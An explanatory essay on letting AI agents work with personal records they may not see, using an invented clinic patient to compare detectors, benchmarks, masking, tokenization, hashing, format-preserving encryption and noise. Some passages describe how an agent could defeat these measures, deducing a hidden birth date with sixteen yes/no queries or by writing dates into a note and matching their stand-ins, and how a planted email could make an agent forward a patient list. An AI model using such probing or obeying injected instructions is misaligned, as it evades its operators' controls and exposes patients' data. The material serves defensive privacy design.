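# Should AI agents be able to complete tasks on data they are never allowed to see?

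## What it means for an agent not to see data

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, such as databases, browsers and email. Clinics, banks and public offices want agents to book appointments, make payments and write letters, and most of that work uses records about people. Often the organisation does not want the model to read those records, or has no right to share them, partly because the model usually runs on another company's computers. Engineers have therefore built several ways for an agent to work on a record while part of it stays hidden. How well these work depends on what "hidden" means and whom the organisation is hiding the data from.

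### How data reach the model

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. The agent decides what to do next, does it, looks at the result and repeats until the job is finished, according to *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026). Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. "The model never runs anything on its own," says *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

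Take a clinic whose doctor will be away on Tuesday. Its agent must move a patient's appointment, check that her insurance covers the new visit, and email her the new time. The patient is invented, and so is her record:

| Field | Raw value | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Lopez | Direct identifier |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | Quasi-identifier |
| Postcode | 60640 | Quasi-identifier |
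| Insurance member number | 4402 8815 7763 | Direct identifier |
| Diagnosis | Type 2 diabetes | Sensitive, but shared by millions |
| Email | maria.lopez@example.com | Direct identifier |

A raw value is the true content of a field. A direct identifier points to one person, or nearly so, by itself. Names count as direct identifiers even though several people can share one. A quasi-identifier is a detail that doesn't identify anyone alone but may in combination with others. For example, if 30,000 people live in a postcode area and their birth dates are spread over about 30,000 days, a postcode and full birth date together match about one person on average.

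The rebooking goes like this:

1. The clinic's software sends the model a request with the receptionist's instruction and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model answers with a structured request of its own: look up the patient who has the 10:00 appointment on Tuesday.
3. The clinic's software runs that lookup on the clinic's own database and gets the record back.
4. The software sends the model a new request, which holds the original instruction, the model's call and the record.
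5. The model asks for the free slots, then for an insurance check, then for the booking, then for the email. Each time the software runs the tool and reports back, until the model produces a closing message instead of a call.

The data leave the clinic at step 4. Everything in a request is part of the model's context and goes to the provider, the company that runs the model. The trust boundary is the line that raw data must not cross, which here lies between the clinic's computers and the provider's. In the ordinary set-up, nothing stops the record from crossing it.

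Maria Lopez's record is also sent to Anthropic more than once. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the interface does not carry the conversation over between requests, so the customer's software sends all of it every time. The rebooking takes five tool calls and therefore six requests, five of which contain the record. Since 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, customers can also use a trial feature that keeps the conversation on the server, so their software sends only what is new. The record is then sent once and stays on the server for at most an hour after the last use.

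The model often has to write a value out as well as read it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an engineering article about a common standard for connecting agents to other systems, describes an agent that copies the transcript of a sales meeting into a customer database. The whole transcript passes through the model twice, once when it arrives and once when the model repeats it in the next call. Maria Lopez's email address also passes through twice.

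The clinic can only partly clean its data beforehand, because the agent picks its sources as it goes. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will touch. Secrets also turn up where nobody meant to put them. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that printed the full command line of a running program, including the access key to a cloud service. The key became part of the agent's transcript and stayed there for every later turn. Some tools also run on the provider's servers. When a Claude model searches the web, Anthropic's servers normally run the search and feed the results to the model before the customer's software receives anything, so a filter at the clinic can't screen the results before the model sees them.

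With chatbots, an organisation only had to check the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that this is not enough for agents, because sensitive data also sit in the queries an agent writes, the rows it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools, its stored memory and its messages to other agents. The clinic's agent could send the provider the whole record five times and still finish with "Appointment moved", which contains no sensitive data.

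### Reading a value, using it, deducing it

People who say that an agent must not "see" a birth date usually mean that the raw value must not be in the model's context. This is the easiest of the three senses to check, because one can search every request to the model for "14 March 1961" in all the ways the date can be written.

An agent can also use a value it has not read. In an example from Anthropic's engineering article, an agent has to move customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. The model writes a short program to copy the rows, and the customer's software runs it. If the program prints the rows for the model to inspect, the software first replaces the details with labels such as [EMAIL_1]. It restores the real details when the data go to the next tool, so they travel from one system to the other, Anthropic writes, "but never through the model".

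At the clinic, the agent would tell the email tool to write to [EMAIL_1], and a resolver, a program inside the trust boundary, would put in Maria Lopez's actual address. The agent would never read the address, but it could still misuse it, for example by emailing her forty times or sending her another patient's test results.

An agent may also be able to deduce data that is hidden from it. If the clinic hides the diagnosis field but leaves the appointment type, which reads "diabetic eye screening", the agent can still infer that the patient has diabetes. Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) retells an old story about this kind of deduction. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. A man then greets the priest and tells another guest that he was the first person to confess to him. If that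 guest also heard the priest's remark, he can work out that the man is the murderer without being told.

An agent that can ask enough questions can work out a birth date even when no visible field hints at it. Suppose an insurance tool never returns a birth date and only answers yes or no to whether a patient had turned 65 by a given date. Each answer shows whether she was born on or before a particular day, and an agent that chooses the day well halves the possibilities each time. After *k* answers it can tell apart 2^*k* dates. The past 110 years contain about 40,000 days, and 2^16 is 65,536, so sixteen questions are enough to find a birth date such as 14 March 1961. A limit of five questions would leave about 1,250 possible dates.

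This sort of leak is hard to police because each of those sixteen answers is harmless alone. Lahjouji and Colaco use "inference" only for a single response that reveals something unseen, and "compositional leakage" for a secret that emerges only from several responses together. They count the latter as one of the two least-protected risks in their survey. In the following chapters, "inference leakage" covers both.

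An agent may therefore be unable to read the birth date and still have it in the other two senses. The field in its context contains [DATE_1]. The agent passes [DATE_1] to the insurer's tool, the resolver fills in the real date, and the insurer confirms the cover. Meanwhile, the agent asks its sixteen questions and works out the date from the answers. Until then, no request to the provider contains the date. A search of the tool results would find nothing wrong.

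### Whom the data are kept from

The most obvious party is the provider. Security researchers usually model it as "honest but curious", which for Xia and Park means that it runs the model correctly but may retain what customers send. How much it retains depends on the contract. OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default, to look for abuse, and lets approved customers opt out. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps no conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, for which it requires 30-day retention. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the contents for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to retain prompts or responses "after a request is processed". This promise is useful,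 but the provider still receives and processes the record, so deleting it afterwards does not help a clinic that has a duty not to hand it over.

Hiding data from the model itself matters because the agent can repeat anything in the model's context. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines has no outside provider to worry about, but the agent may still copy a diagnosis into a log or save it to memory. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data saved to memory can surface in a later session with a different user.

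Outside recipients are the people and services that the agent writes to or calls, such as the insurer, the patient's employer, or a scheduling add-on from a small software firm. The agent may be entitled to read a value that it should not pass on to them. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents disclose when they call third-party tools, gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate in a request to arrange a delivery but not in a request for product support.

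Finally, an attacker with no access to the clinic can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as an incoming email that tells the agent to forward the day's patient list to a certain address. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because a model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. The attack can succeed even if the agent can't read the list, as long as the agent can attach it to an email.

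The methods for hiding data differ in which of these parties they address:

- Redaction removes a value, or puts a label such as [NAME] in its place for good, and so keeps it from all four parties, and from every tool that might have needed it.
- Masking overwrites characters, so that the member number reads ****7763, and protects against the same parties, but only for the part it overwrites.
- Tokenization, which replaces a value with a stand-in that a separate store can turn back into the original, addresses the provider and the model.
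- Surrogate values, realistic but false ones such as an invented name, also address the provider and the model.
- References, which the agent passes to a tool and a resolver exchanges for raw values, keep those values from the provider and the model while the tool's recipient gets them in full.
- A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area whose operator cannot read the data inside, addresses the provider alone, because a model running in the enclave reads everything.
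- Information-flow control, in which software labels each value and blocks any call that would carry it somewhere forbidden, addresses outside recipients and attackers.

A clinic wastes its money if it is worried about its provider but buys protection against attackers. It can just as easily make the reverse mistake.

### When a flow of information is proper

None of this settles which party should get which information. To decide that, researchers on agents most often use the account of privacy in Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law review article about surveillance in public places. Nissenbaum argued that each setting has its own norms about which information people may ask for and where it may go next, and rejected the idea that information is either private or public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates both kinds of norm.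 A physician may ask your age, but a bank teller may not. The physician may describe your symptoms to a colleague to get help with a diagnosis, but should leave out your name.

Nissenbaum's 2019 article gives the developed form of the theory, in which judging an information flow requires specifying five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves (for example, with consent, in confidence, or because a law requires it). *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) applies this to a patient booking a doctor's appointment by phone. The patient is the sender, the health care provider is the recipient, the information is a phone number and a medical history, and the terms include the purpose of the call and American health-privacy law.

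Purpose is not named among the five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Work on agents has mostly included it anyway. *The Claws in Plain Sight*, for example, treats a disclosure as acceptable only if it suits the recipient and the user's task needs it.

Under Nissenbaum's theory, Maria Lopez's birth date may go to her insurer for a coverage check, but not to the scheduling add-on, which needs only a time and a room. Her diagnosis may go to the doctor who takes over the appointment, but not into an email that her family might open. The provider is a harder case, because patients and clinics settled what a receptionist may read when no third company was also reading the records. For new flows of data, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established norm, then asks whose interests the new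 practice serves, how it affects wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it helps or harms the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which is bad for them and for medicine. But a clinic that answers faster and loses fewer appointments is also good for medicine. The clinic must still decide how much weight to give each of these considerations.

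Nissenbaum denies that privacy is the same as secrecy, or as data minimisation, the legal principle of disclosing no more than a purpose needs. On her view, a model that reads the birth date does not violate privacy if the provider is an acceptable recipient on acceptable terms. An agent can also violate privacy without reading any data, by telling the email tool to send [DIAGNOSIS_1] to Maria Lopez's employer.

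## Finding the values that must be hidden

Software can only hide a value that it has found. When the clinic's agent looks up Maria Lopez, most of her details arrive in labelled database fields, which are easy to hide. But the agent may also read a referral letter, an email from her daughter or an error log, where a birth date can appear mid-sentence. The clinic needs a detector, a program that marks personal data in such text, and it has to run inside the trust boundary before anything goes to the provider. The detector can miss a value, which the provider then receives raw, or mark a harmless one, which hides a fact the agent may need.

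Researchers measure these two errors separately. Recall is the share of personal values that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are personal. The usual combined score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. It weighs the two equally, so a detector can have a respectable F1 and still let many personal values through.

### How detectors work

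The oldest detectors search for patterns. An American social security number, for example, has three, two and four digits with hyphens between them. Programmers can add a checksum, a sum that real numbers of a given type must satisfy. For payment cards the test works like this, with 4111 1111 1111 1111 as the example:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s.
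2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit that is above 9. Here there are none.
3. Add up all the digits: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10, as 30 is.

The number 1234 5678 9012 3456 fails the checksum because its total, 64, is not a multiple of 10. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so a tenth of all sixteen-digit numbers pass. The checksum removes most false alarms, but it can't show what a number is for. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of an order number that happens to be 4111 1111 1111 1111, which a detector should leave alone. Hsu and Berlin also want a detector to flag a number that a customer presents as a credit card, even if it fails the checksum. That seems right, because someone who mistypes one digit of a real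 card has still revealed the other fifteen.

Patterns miss most names. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of patterns on 100 synthetic résumés. The patterns found every email address, phone number and birth date, but none of the referees' names, because a name like "Greta Fontaine" has no fixed format.

Other detectors are small language models trained to label stretches of text. In "Please ring Maria Lopez today", such a model labels "Maria" as the beginning of a name, "Lopez" as the end of it and everything else as not personal. It uses the surrounding words, so it can find names that weren't in its training data. When Yashwant and colleagues added one to their patterns, they caught all the personal values, and processing took about 13 milliseconds longer per résumé. But their résumés shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names. Real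 text is harder, and *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a report on one such model, gives as examples local formats for phone and tax numbers, and signatures, quoted replies, forms and logs that mix personal data with everything else.

An organisation can also give a large language model the text and a list of categories, and ask it to pick out the personal values. A large model can often distinguish a pupil called Alex from the Alex who has five apples in a maths problem. This method is slower and costs more, and if the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider receives the raw text, which is what the clinic wanted to prevent. *PII-Bench* (2026), a test with 2,842 samples, found that large models detect personal data adequately but are much worse at working out which of it a request needs.

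### Ordinary numbers that look personal

Mathematics lessons are hard for detectors because they are full of harmless numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform. The platform had removed personal data with Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with a span-labelling model. The researchers found that 65% of the redacted messages had non-personal content removed. In one case, the software removed the decimals from a pupil's division, probably 9351 / 7 = 1335.8571, because it classified them as a driving licence number.

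The platform's software had also missed 159 names. Small differences in typing can affect whether software finds a name. For example, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

The researchers then filled the gaps with invented values and compared detectors on the restored transcripts. Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 dates and 344 driving licence numbers, although the transcripts contained only a handful of real ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a large model, wrongly flagged 16 dates and no licence numbers when the researchers told it which messages were mathematical. But it found only 76% of the personal data, about the same as Presidio's 75%. The comparison may overstate Gemini's accuracy, because a large model also helped produce the labels used as the correct answers.

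A clinic's records are full of numbers, such as doses, blood pressures and laboratory results. A detector that removed these numbers would make the records useless to the agent, and possibly dangerous.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free span-labelling model that is small enough to run on a laptop, so a clinic can keep it inside the trust boundary. OpenAI (2026) explains in the model card, the document that describes the model and its limits, how it works:

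1. The model reads the text in one pass and takes account of the words on both sides of each word or part of a word.
2. For each of these pieces it gives a probability to 33 labels. One label means "not personal". The other 32 mark the beginning, middle or end of a value, or a value that is a single piece, for each of eight kinds of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.
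3. A decoder then picks the most probable sequence of labels that is valid as a whole, so that a name cannot end before it has begun. Users can adjust this step to mark more text, at the cost of more false alarms.

None of the eight kinds covers health. On Maria Lopez's record, the filter should mark her name and birth date but leave "Type 2 diabetes" in place. A clinic that wants diagnoses hidden would have to train the filter further, because an instruction can't change its categories.

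OpenAI tested its filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts, and measured a precision of 94.0%, a recall of 98.0% and an F1 of 0.960. Many of the apparent errors were personal values that the collection's makers had not labelled, and leaving those out raised F1 to 0.974. On SPY, a collection of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, F1 was only 0.545. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 data sets and found a similar gap. The filter scored 0.855 on texts from the makers of PII-Masking-300k and about 0.46 on the medical and legal texts.

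Part of this gap arises because SPY counts only the data of the person asking the question, so the filter loses points whenever it marks somebody else's name. In Uppala's test, the filter found 82% of the medical values, but only 32% of what it marked counted as correct. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 0.96. A clinic could expect some improvement from training the filter on its own labelled examples, though probably less, because SPY's texts are synthetic and resemble one another.

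Synthetic test sets can also be too easy. In a later collection from the makers of PII-Masking-300k, Hsu and Berlin found sentences such as "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the makers had labelled as containing a passport number although it doesn't mention a passport. When Hsu and Berlin relabelled the texts and asked for evidence of what each number was, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples in five categories had no support beyond the original label. OpenAI's test merged passport numbers, tax numbers and ten other types into one "account number" category. A detector can therefore do well by marking anything that looks like a code, even though many codes in an invoice or a server log identify no one.

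Real documents also give fewer clues. OpenAI tested the filter on values with a clue just before them ("This is my home landline number") and without one. Without the clue, recall fell from 86% to 58% overall, and from 89% to 22% for dates. This is a problem for agents because a tool may return a spreadsheet row whose column headings are a hundred lines further up. The filter also has trouble connecting distant parts of a long text. If a customer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later, recall drops as the distance grows.

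Tests disagree about how well the filter works in languages other than English. Uppala measured an F1 below 0.05 for names in Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI's synthetic tests gave about 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian. Uppala's texts came from news and encyclopedic sources, where many names probably belong to public figures, whom the filter is meant to ignore. But English reached 0.40 on the same test, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

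OpenAI's launch announcement described the filter as suited to "noisy, real-world text", but the model card warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and specialised identifiers. The card also recommends human review for medical and legal work, and says that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

### RedactionBench

Long, realistic documents are a better test for an agent's detector. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 hand-labelled documents from 11 domains, each of a different type, such as a bank statement, discharge summary or server log. Of these, 101 are based on real documents and the other 99 were generated. The median document has 108 labelled spans, while a typical text from AI4Privacy, the group behind PII-Masking-300k, has three.

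Some of the labelled values are mandatory, which means that a detector should hide them in any setting. An access key is an example. Others are contextual, so whether to hide them depends on who will read the document and why. The score is:

R-Score = total coverage of mandatory values / (number of mandatory values + penalties)

Suppose a letter contains ten mandatory values, and a detector hides nine of them and half of the tenth. Its coverage is 9.5. If it also hides all the harmless text between labelled values in two places, each mistake adds 2 to the denominator, and the score is 9.5/14, or 0.68. A score of about 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the secrets leaked. Hiding a contextual value cleanly usually doesn't change the score, but hiding only part of it lowers the score.

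Brynjólfsson and colleagues compared 35 models. The best mean score was 0.71, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which edited the documents with file-editing tools:

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (such as pay slips) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Medical | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Legal | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Logs | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
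| All 200 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

These large models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The low scores on logs matter most for agents, because agents read a lot of program output, which is also where stray access keys turn up.

A clinic that won't send raw text to a provider can't use Claude or GPT-5.4 as its detector. It could run an open model on its own machines, but the best of these, Qwen3.5, scored 0.59 overall, hardly more than the far smaller Privacy Filter. But on a subset of 48 ordinary documents, without code or logs, Qwen3.5 scored 0.80 and Privacy Filter scored 0.64.

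The researchers also asked 85 people to redact parts of these ordinary documents. On average, the participants hid 89.4% of the mandatory values and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but they hid only 47.7% of the contextual values. Some hid nearly all the contextual values and others almost none, so they seem to have had different ideas of what is private, and no detector could satisfy all of them.

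Some of the errors detectors make on other tests are therefore disagreements about what counts as private. Hsu and Berlin met the same problem when they asked two large models to judge a sample of their relabelled cases. The models agreed with them in only 68% and 72% of the disputed cases from the five troublesome categories. RedactionBench avoids most of this disagreement by making contextual values optional, so scores below 1 mostly reflect missed values, imprecise boundaries and over-redaction. People make these mistakes too, mainly by hiding too much. The participants' majority choices scored 0.77 on the 48 documents, below GPT-5.4's 0.81.

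For contextual values, somebody at the clinic has to write down what should be hidden from whom, which is the question contextual integrity addresses. *RedacBench*, a different test with a similar name, includes such rules. It pairs 514 human-written texts with 187 security policies, and a detector has to remove whatever the given policy forbids.

### From one value to a whole run

An agent may encounter dozens of personal values in a single run, so even a detector with 98% recall can often miss at least one. Suppose there are 50 values, and the detector has a 98% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and on average one value leaks per run. To hide everything in 95% of runs, the detector would need to catch about 99.9% of values.

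In practice the misses are not independent. Yashwant and colleagues tested patterns on 100 résumés, each with nine values to hide, and the patterns caught 88.9% of the values. If the misses were independent, about 35 of the résumés would have had every value hidden. None did, because every résumé named a referee and the patterns missed the referee every time.

Repetition can also raise the chance of a clean run. If the 50 values are ten values that each appear five times in the same form, and the detector catches either every copy of a value or none, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%. But people also write names in lower case, shorten them or misspell them, and each variant is another chance for the detector to miss the name. A single missed "maria lopez" reveals whose name is hidden in the rest of the letter.

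With 50 values per run and 98% recall, the share of clean runs could be anywhere from 0, if every run leaks exactly one value, to 98%, if all the misses fall in 2% of the runs. A clinic therefore needs to count clean runs on its own documents and check recall for each kind of value. *REDACT* (2026), a test covering 51 kinds of personal data in 25 languages, reports that high overall scores often hide severe failures on particular kinds. In Uppala's tests, for example, Privacy Filter's average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses but 0.40 for people's names.

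### Data in labelled columns

A database column called "date of birth" needs no detector. Someone at the clinic decides once that the agent may not see this column, and the software hides everything in it, even values that don't look like dates, so there isn't a 2% chance of a miss on every row. Mistakes can still happen, such as when someone forgets to list a new column or a receptionist types a phone number into the address field. But a person can check a list of columns in an afternoon, and nobody can check ten years of letters that quickly. Columns for comments or notes contain free text, so they need a detector just as letters do.

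Labelled fields also help with free text. When the agent opens Maria Lopez's referral letter, the clinic's software already has her name, birth date and member number, and can search the letter for them. Yashwant and colleagues searched for names this way. Their software took the résumé owner's name from the request and searched for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitalization. It found the owner's name in all 100 résumés without using a model. The same rule would find "MARIA LOPEZ" and "Maria", but not the misspelling "Lopes" or her daughter's name.

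The clinic can also reduce the free text its agent reads. To move Tuesday's appointment, the agent needs only a few fields and a list of open slots, so the lookup tool can return those and leave the doctor's notes in the database.

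## Redaction, masking, tokenization and surrogate values

Once the clinic's software has found Maria Lopez's birth date, it has to replace the date with something else. The agent must do its job using the replacement, and someone with access to the provider's logs may try to infer the real date from it.

### The four methods on one record

Of the four replacement methods, only tokenization always keeps a store that leads back to the real value. On the clinic's record the four look like this:

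| Field | Redaction | Masking | Tokenization | Surrogate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | [NAME] | M**** L**** | NAME_7Q2X | Ruth Keller |
| Date of birth | [DATE] | ** **** 1961 | DATE_K4MB | 2 November 1958 |
| Postcode | [POSTCODE] | 606** | POST_9TRW | 73114 |
| Member number | [NUMBER] | **** **** 7763 | NUM_3HZC | 7719 0346 2285 |
| Email | [EMAIL] | m****@example.com | EMAIL_V8LD | ruth.keller@example.com |

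Tokenization and surrogate values overlap. If the software records that the surrogate Ruth Keller stands for Maria Lopez, it can restore the real name later, just as it can with the token NAME_7Q2X. Without that record, it can't restore the name, just as it can't after redaction.

Partial masking reveals more than it seems to. Suppose the insurer has five million members across the country, and someone has its membership list. About 500 members have a number ending in 7763. If their birth years are spread evenly over 80 years, about six of them were born in 1961. The visible part of the postcode places the person in Chicago, which probably leaves only Maria Lopez.

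### What each method keeps

Each method removes some properties of a value and keeps others. The table lists tokenization and surrogates by the techniques that produce them, and adds two methods that only make a value less precise.

| Method | Type | Sameness across mentions | Format | Order | Size | Link to the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction with a label | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
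| Masking all but the last digits | Usually | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Random stand-in with a stored mapping | If labelled | Yes, while the mapping lasts | No | No | No | Only through the store |
| Keyed hash | If labelled | Yes, under one key | No | No | No | Only with the key |
| Random surrogate with a stored mapping | Yes | Yes, while the mapping lasts | Yes | No | No | Only through the store |
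| Format-preserving encryption | Yes | Yes, under one key | Yes | No | No | Only with the key |
| Coarsening, such as a date to its year | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Roughly | Yes, but vaguer |
| Added noise | Yes | Only if reused | Yes | Mostly | Roughly | Roughly |

Each property of the original data that a replacement preserves helps the agent. If the same patient always has the same replacement identifier, the agent can tell that a referral letter and an appointment concern one patient. If a replacement number keeps the original format, the agent can enter it in a form that requires twelve digits. Preserving the order of ages lets the agent put the oldest patients first, preserving the size of measurements lets it work out a dose, and keeping the real postcode lets it find the nearest pharmacy.

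The same properties help someone guess the hidden values. Anyone can look up a real postcode, and a stand-in that appears in the schedule every Monday morning is probably a dialysis patient or a member of staff. If a list keeps its order, someone who knows the ages of the patients just above and below Maria Lopez knows hers to within a year or two.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a system that cleans prompts before they reach a provider, defines this idea precisely with a game. An attacker picks two prompts that agree in every property the method is meant to keep. The software picks one of them at random, cleans it and shows the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which prompt it came from. If no attacker can do noticeably better than chance, the cleaned text reveals only the kept properties. Redaction passes this test because "My age is 26"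 and "My age is 81" both become "My age is [ ]".

### Stored mappings and hashes

The simplest reversible technique uses a table of names and their replacements. When the software first finds the patient name "Maria Lopez", it generates a random string such as NAME_7Q2X, checks that the string is not already in use and saves the pair. Later mentions get the same string. No amount of computing can recover her name from the string alone, because the string was not derived from it. The weak point is the table, since anyone who steals it can match every string to its name.

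Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object to such tables because they grow with every value, each user needs a separate one, and keeping people's data after a session is hard to reconcile with laws that let people demand its deletion. A single secret key per user avoids the storage. But a table can also make deletion easier, because the clinic can erase Maria Lopez's row, and then old log entries about NAME_7Q2X no longer lead back to her through the table. If the clinic uses one key for all patients, it can't remove the link between her and her token without changing the key for everybody.

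Some programmers avoid both table and key by using a hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string of apparently random characters. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so a hashed birth date looks safe. It isn't, because anyone can run the function forwards:

1. List every date in the past 110 years, which gives about 40,000.
2. Hash each of them, in each of the few ways people write dates.
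3. Look for the hidden hash among the results.

A laptop finishes this in under a second. Longer numbers only take more time. One graphics card can compute a billion hashes per second, so it can try all 10^12 possible twelve-digit member numbers in about 17 minutes.

A keyed hash adds a secret key, so someone without the key can't compute the list of hashes. With one key, the same birth date always produces the same string, so the agent can still tell when two documents give the same date. If the software generates a new key for each session, the same date produces different strings in different sessions. The clinic can't reverse a keyed hash either, but it can use the key to hash all its patients' birth dates and look for a match.

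An agent can sometimes work out a hidden value without the key. Suppose it is allowed to add notes to a patient's record, and the clinic's software replaces dates with stand-ins in whatever the agent reads back. The agent writes a note listing a thousand dates and then opens it. If one of the thousand stand-ins matches the one shown for the patient's birth date, the agent has learned that date. This works against any method that gives repeated values the same stand-in, including a stored mapping, unless the software uses separate stand-ins for what the agent wrote and what was already there.

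### Encryption that keeps the format

Ordinary encryption turns a member number into a long string of seemingly random characters, which many databases and forms reject. Format-preserving encryption turns a twelve-digit number into another twelve-digit number, which the holder of the key can decrypt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a social security number, 055-46-6168, that becomes 569-83-4469. Their other example, an internet address that becomes 97.381.64.35, shows that the programmer has to define the format exactly. The result is invalid because no part of an internet address can exceed 255.

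The usual method is FF1. Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, set it out in a draft for NIST, the American standards agency. On Maria Lopez's member number, 4402 8815 7763, it works like this:

1. Split the number into two halves, 440288 and 157763.
2. Feed the right half and the secret key into a scrambling function, which returns a number that looks random, say 905431.
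3. Add this to the left half, which gives 1345719, and keep the last six digits, 345719.
4. Swap the halves, so that the number is now 157763 345719, and repeat until ten rounds are done.

To decrypt, the software runs the rounds in reverse and subtracts. An encrypted card number has the right length, but only about one in ten will pass the card checksum unless the programmer makes that a requirement.

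Researchers found practical attacks on the method when few inputs are possible, so the draft requires at least a million possible values. Birth dates, with 40,000, fall far short, and so do five-digit postcodes. The clinic could encrypt a birth date and member number together as one long string, but the result would no longer look like a date.

Identical inputs also give identical outputs. Dworkin and Mouha illustrate this with a company that has a database of 100 million payment cards and encrypts only the middle six digits of each number, leaving the other ten readable. About 100 cards share any given middle six digits, and all of them get the same encrypted digits, so anyone who learns one of these card numbers learns the middle digits of the others. The remedy is a "tweak", an extra input that need not be secret. If the software uses each card's ten readable digits as the tweak, the same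 middle six digits almost always encrypt differently.

### Coarser values and noise

A random stand-in is useless when the agent needs to know roughly how old a patient is. The clinic can instead shorten the birth date to the year, "1961", which is still true but shared by far more people. In the earlier example of a postcode area with 30,000 residents, a full birth date matched about one person, while a birth year matches about 365. But the agent can no longer work out anything that depends on the day or month, such as whether a patient born in 1961 had turned 65 by 1 June 2026.

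Adding noise means replacing a number with a random one that is probably close. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this rule, where *x* is the true value and *i* is any value the software might put in its place:

probability of *i* = e^(−ε|*x* − *i*|/2) / (the sum of the same expression over all allowed values)

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how fast the probability of picking a number falls with its distance from the true value. A smaller ε means more noise. If the software allows ages from 10 to 99 and ε is 1, it leaves Maria Lopez's age, 65, unchanged 24% of the time. The result is within two years of her age 72% of the time and within five years 94% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it is within five years only 27% of the time.

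The rule guarantees metric differential privacy, which means that for any two true values *x* and *x′*, and any set of possible outputs, the probability that *x* produces an output in the set is at most e^(ε|*x* − *x′*|) times the probability that *x′* does. At ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely for a 65-year-old as for a 66-year-old. For a 65-year-old and a 75-year-old, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no restriction. Someone who sees the noisy age and has to choose between 65 and 66 will be right at most about 62% of the time, but can be right 96% of the time when choosing between 65 and 75. The method is designed to hide the exact age while letting the agent see that the patient is not a child.

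An ε also means little without a unit. At ε = 1, the noise moves a value by 1.9 units on average. For an age in years, that is enough to be useful, but a salary in dollars changes by only about two dollars, so the provider still sees almost the exact figure.

Agents send the same record repeatedly, five times in the rebooking. If the software adds fresh noise to each request, the provider can average the five noisy ages and cut the typical error by more than half. The software should therefore add the noise once and reuse the result, so it does have to store the noisy age.

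### Prϵϵmpt

Prϵϵmpt, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, combines encryption and noise, on the assumption that sensitive values come in two kinds. For names, card numbers and phone numbers, the model's answer depends only on the format, so Prϵϵmpt encrypts the values and decrypts them in the answer. For ages and salaries, the answer depends on the size of the number, so Prϵϵmpt adds noise, which it can't remove afterwards.

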